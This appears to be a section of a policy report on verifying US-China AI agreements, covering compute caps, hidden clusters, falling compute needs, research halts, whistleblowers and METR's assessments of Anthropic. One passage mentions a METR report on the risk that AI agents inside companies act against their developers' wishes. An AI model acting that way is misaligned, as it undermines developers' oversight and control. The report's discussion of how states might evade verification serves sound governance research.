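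States and companies could also volunteer more information, as some states do with nuclear trade. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions. Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA updates its database twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Krawec rates voluntary reports by AI companies as medium for feasibility because they depend on the companies' goodwill.

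A promise about how a state will behave is much harder to check than a warning. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. The promise may still be useful as a shared norm, but neither side has a good way to tell whether the other is keeping it.

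### Rules triggered by a tested capability

An agreement could require extra precautions once a model can do something dangerous. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely.

To check compliance, a verifier has to know that the developer tested the right model, which signed reports from chips could eventually help confirm. The bigger problem is that a test score shows only the minimum a model can do, and under this rule the developer would benefit from a low score. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (where Scher and Thiergart wrote their study), warns that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

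The rule would also have to cover models that the developer keeps for its own use. This matters most for models that can speed up AI research, because a company may gain more from using such a model privately than from selling it. A full account of the developer's computing could reveal such models indirectly.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best public test of how much inside access can establish about unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

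METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. On Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

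Suppose a treaty required precautions whenever a developer's rate of progress doubled. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at that threshold and its interval extends well above and below it, so eleven weeks inside a cooperative company would not have been enough to determine whether the rule applied.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for itself. Both sides had access to the private data, so better access would not necessarily have ended the disagreement. A rule of this kind needs either a threshold whose crossing can be clearly determined from the available measurements, or a procedure for deciding unclear cases.

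Readers of the assessment can check less than METR could, because the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

An earlier exercise went more smoothly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to the conclusions. One likely reason for the difference is the subject. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research is valuable to competitors, and a treaty on AI development would need that kind of evidence.

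Under a treaty, inspectors from both sides might see everything and publish only a joint verdict. Each government would then have to trust its own inspectors to judge the evidence and the other side's inspectors to keep it secret.

### Comparing the proposed caps with what outsiders can detect

A cap on training compute avoids most of the problems of testing, since it limits the size of a training run whatever the resulting model can do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them. Four set a strict cap on the total computing for one model:

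- 10²⁴ FLOP, in a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues
- 10²⁵ FLOP, in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues
- 10²⁷ FLOP, in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues
- 10²⁷ FLOP, in *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre

The strictest cap would rule out a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need to reach each level at 35% utilisation. It includes 10²⁶ FLOP for comparison, although none of the four proposals sets a strict cap at that level.

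| Training compute | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 33 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 months | 33 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 years | 11 months | 33 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 90 years | 9 years | 11 months |

Outside observation cannot enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which outsiders would probably miss, could exceed it in about a month. If the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP, the same site would need most of a year to exceed it. A site of 10,000 chips would need only a month, and although outsiders can usually find a site that large, a determined state might be able to hide it.

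Hidden clusters are much less of a threat to a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A site of 10,000 chips would need nine years to reach it, by which time its hardware would be obsolete. Even a site of 100,000 chips, which would be hard to conceal, would need 11 months. At this cap, known data centres are the greater risk. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, and the verifier would need evidence from inside the data centre to know whether that computation was for training.

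Some of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. Miotti and colleagues set this limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and Aguirre at 10²⁰, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Their licensing rules start much lower, at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. A cluster of 100 chips is easy to hide, so licensing at that scale depends on companies coming forward, and it can work for those that want to operate legally.

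Scher and colleagues' draft would go further and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips would need almost six years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unmonitored group poses little threat. But a developer might spread one training run across many sites, and 625 groups of 16 would total 10,000 chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, though a skilled cheat might disguise that traffic.

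Lower caps also give inspectors more places to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Those figures probably miss some private and Chinese sites.

Tracking new chips from the factory would make the search for hidden clusters easier over time. If every new chip went into a monitored building, the verifier would have to search only once, when the agreement began. But smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips, and Barnett warns that states expecting an agreement might stockpile more before it took effect.

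### How falling compute needs erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the amount needed today. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that g is about six. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ in a year, 2.8 × 10²⁵ in two years and 4.6 × 10²⁴ in three. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nine years to train it now, about 18 months if it started a year from now, three months if it started in two years, and about two weeks if it started in three.

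To keep the same model out of reach, negotiators would have to lower the cap tenfold about every 15 months. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, which would require a tenfold cut anywhere from every two years to every seven months. Each cut would bring the cap closer to a level that small hidden clusters could exceed. Within two or three years, a cap that starts at a safely verifiable 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore become either too high to prevent the danger or too low to enforce.

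The cap itself might slow this decline. Scher cites research that found some of the most important improvements bring different benefits at small and large scales, so researchers need large experiments to prove them. A cap would make such experiments harder, but it is uncertain how much this would help, because many other improvements came from small experiments. Anyone who wanted a cap to last would have to consider restricting the research too.

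### A halt and restrictions on research

A halt would forbid further development of frontier models. The simplest version, switching the computers off, is easier to check at declared sites than a cap, since inspectors can confirm that a computer has no power without learning anything about what it was used for. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also shut down the models people already use. A halt that let those models keep running would need ways to tell training from inference, as a cap does.

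*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check that researchers had stopped looking for more efficient methods. It lists 28 measures, including code reviews by AI, resident auditors, search warrants and sting operations. Five of them discourage or prevent research rather than check for it, and some of the others are not ready to use.

Small experiments are the hardest to detect. A study by Barnett, which Scher cites, traced the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Researchers still need larger experiments to learn which ideas work at scale, and those would be easier to notice.

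People may be easier to monitor than chips. Scher thinks the number of researchers who could advance the frontier is probably in the tens of thousands. A secret project would have to recruit some of them and keep them quiet. If a project employed 50 people and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 64% chance that at least one reported it that year. With 200 people, the chance would be 98%. A state could lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' relatives as well. Money can also encourage people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

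Scher guesses informally that banning the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, at 10% of the effort compute needs would fall by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, and a tenfold drop would take nearly 13 years. The real slowdown could be smaller, because the remaining researchers might concentrate on the most promising ideas.

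AI systems that can do research would make interviews and whistleblowers less reliable as checks. A secret project would need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers, and its owner could copy the AI researchers at will. Scher expects AI to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect. An agreement that depended on interviews and whistleblowers would therefore work better if it came early.

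### How soon verification could be ready

Scher and Thiergart were the most optimistic about an early start. They wrote in 2024 that states with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even ones needed very soon, if they allowed enough access. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Most of the other methods would take years of research.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility that could analyse private data without revealing it. They thought an international system for detecting AI emergencies might become verifiable in the same period, but were less sure.

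Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use external devices that monitor network traffic or physical signals such as power use, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the first three until researchers have made substantial progress, and they do not give a date for that.

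The main disagreement is over what states would tolerate. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work without exposing it. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are committed enough to open their data centres. Krawec also considers political limits, giving a full hardware inventory a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one, even though it needs no new technology.

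The three studies also cover different amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so their findings don't show that states could verify a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres, which makes their proposals more relevant to low caps.

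Scher and Thiergart also favour dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, which would need only minor changes to existing technology. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the connections between groups would be too slow for large training runs, though fast enough to carry ordinary text. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the limits but would not have to see any code. A cheat might find training methods that need less communication, so the limits would have to change with the technology.

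Several layers together could give much better odds of exposing a violation than any one alone. If the six layers were independent and each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. But a state that could intimidate whistleblowers could probably coach people for interviews too. If the three personnel layers succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would fall to 76%.

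Past estimates give some reason to expect delays. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor, in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari reports that the flexHEG still had no working prototype in April 2026. But such forecasts assume a serious effort, and nobody has yet made an effort on the scale these studies call for.

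MIRI campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, so it has an interest in presenting verification as achievable. Its researchers' warnings, including Scher's about small clusters and Barnett's about copied weights, are therefore more credible, while their hopes for what inspectors could do right away warrant more caution.

### Political obstacles

Sceptics can reasonably object that verification would give a rival's inspectors an excellent opportunity to spy. Former US officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that even talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could see that as a reason to reveal as little as possible, and they would have far more to lose by admitting inspectors than by holding talks.

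Supporters reply that verification can report whether the rules are being followed without revealing the underlying data, and that it can exempt small-scale computing. But the methods that would best protect secrets need years of development, and the methods available now, such as inspectors and interviews, are the most intrusive. Governments that want an agreement soon would have to risk exposing more of their secrets than if they waited.

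Military sites are especially difficult. Barnett notes that states may have large numbers of AI chips in secret facilities and refuse to let anyone count them. A treaty could exclude those sites, but then each side could move forbidden work there. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for stricter terms, since it allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But Scher points out that no member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows how a major power would respond.

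Sceptics can also argue that cheating is too easy for verification to work, since clusters are getting harder to find and models are easy to copy. Under the standard Nitze described, a few undetected small clusters would be acceptable if they could not produce anything of military significance. This answer is fairly good today for a high compute cap, but it gets weaker each year as compute needs fall, and it does not work for research that needs only a handful of chips.

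Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose private information, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They suggest strictly limiting what monitoring devices can record and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These safeguards would reduce the risk of abuse but could slow the response to a real violation.

The two governments have not started negotiating these details. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The measures the two countries have announced do not include inspections or limits on training. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) lists mistrust and American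 accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to closer cooperation.

Export controls have mixed effects on the prospects for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that the controls make verification easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say that new American chip restrictions are straining relations with China.

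Attitudes could change quickly after a disaster or a near miss. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that shared danger can lead even hostile powers to cooperate. But a crisis would not shorten the years of engineering that the more discreet methods require. If governments wanted an agreement within months, they would have to rely on methods that already worked and on whatever access each was willing to give the other's inspectors.
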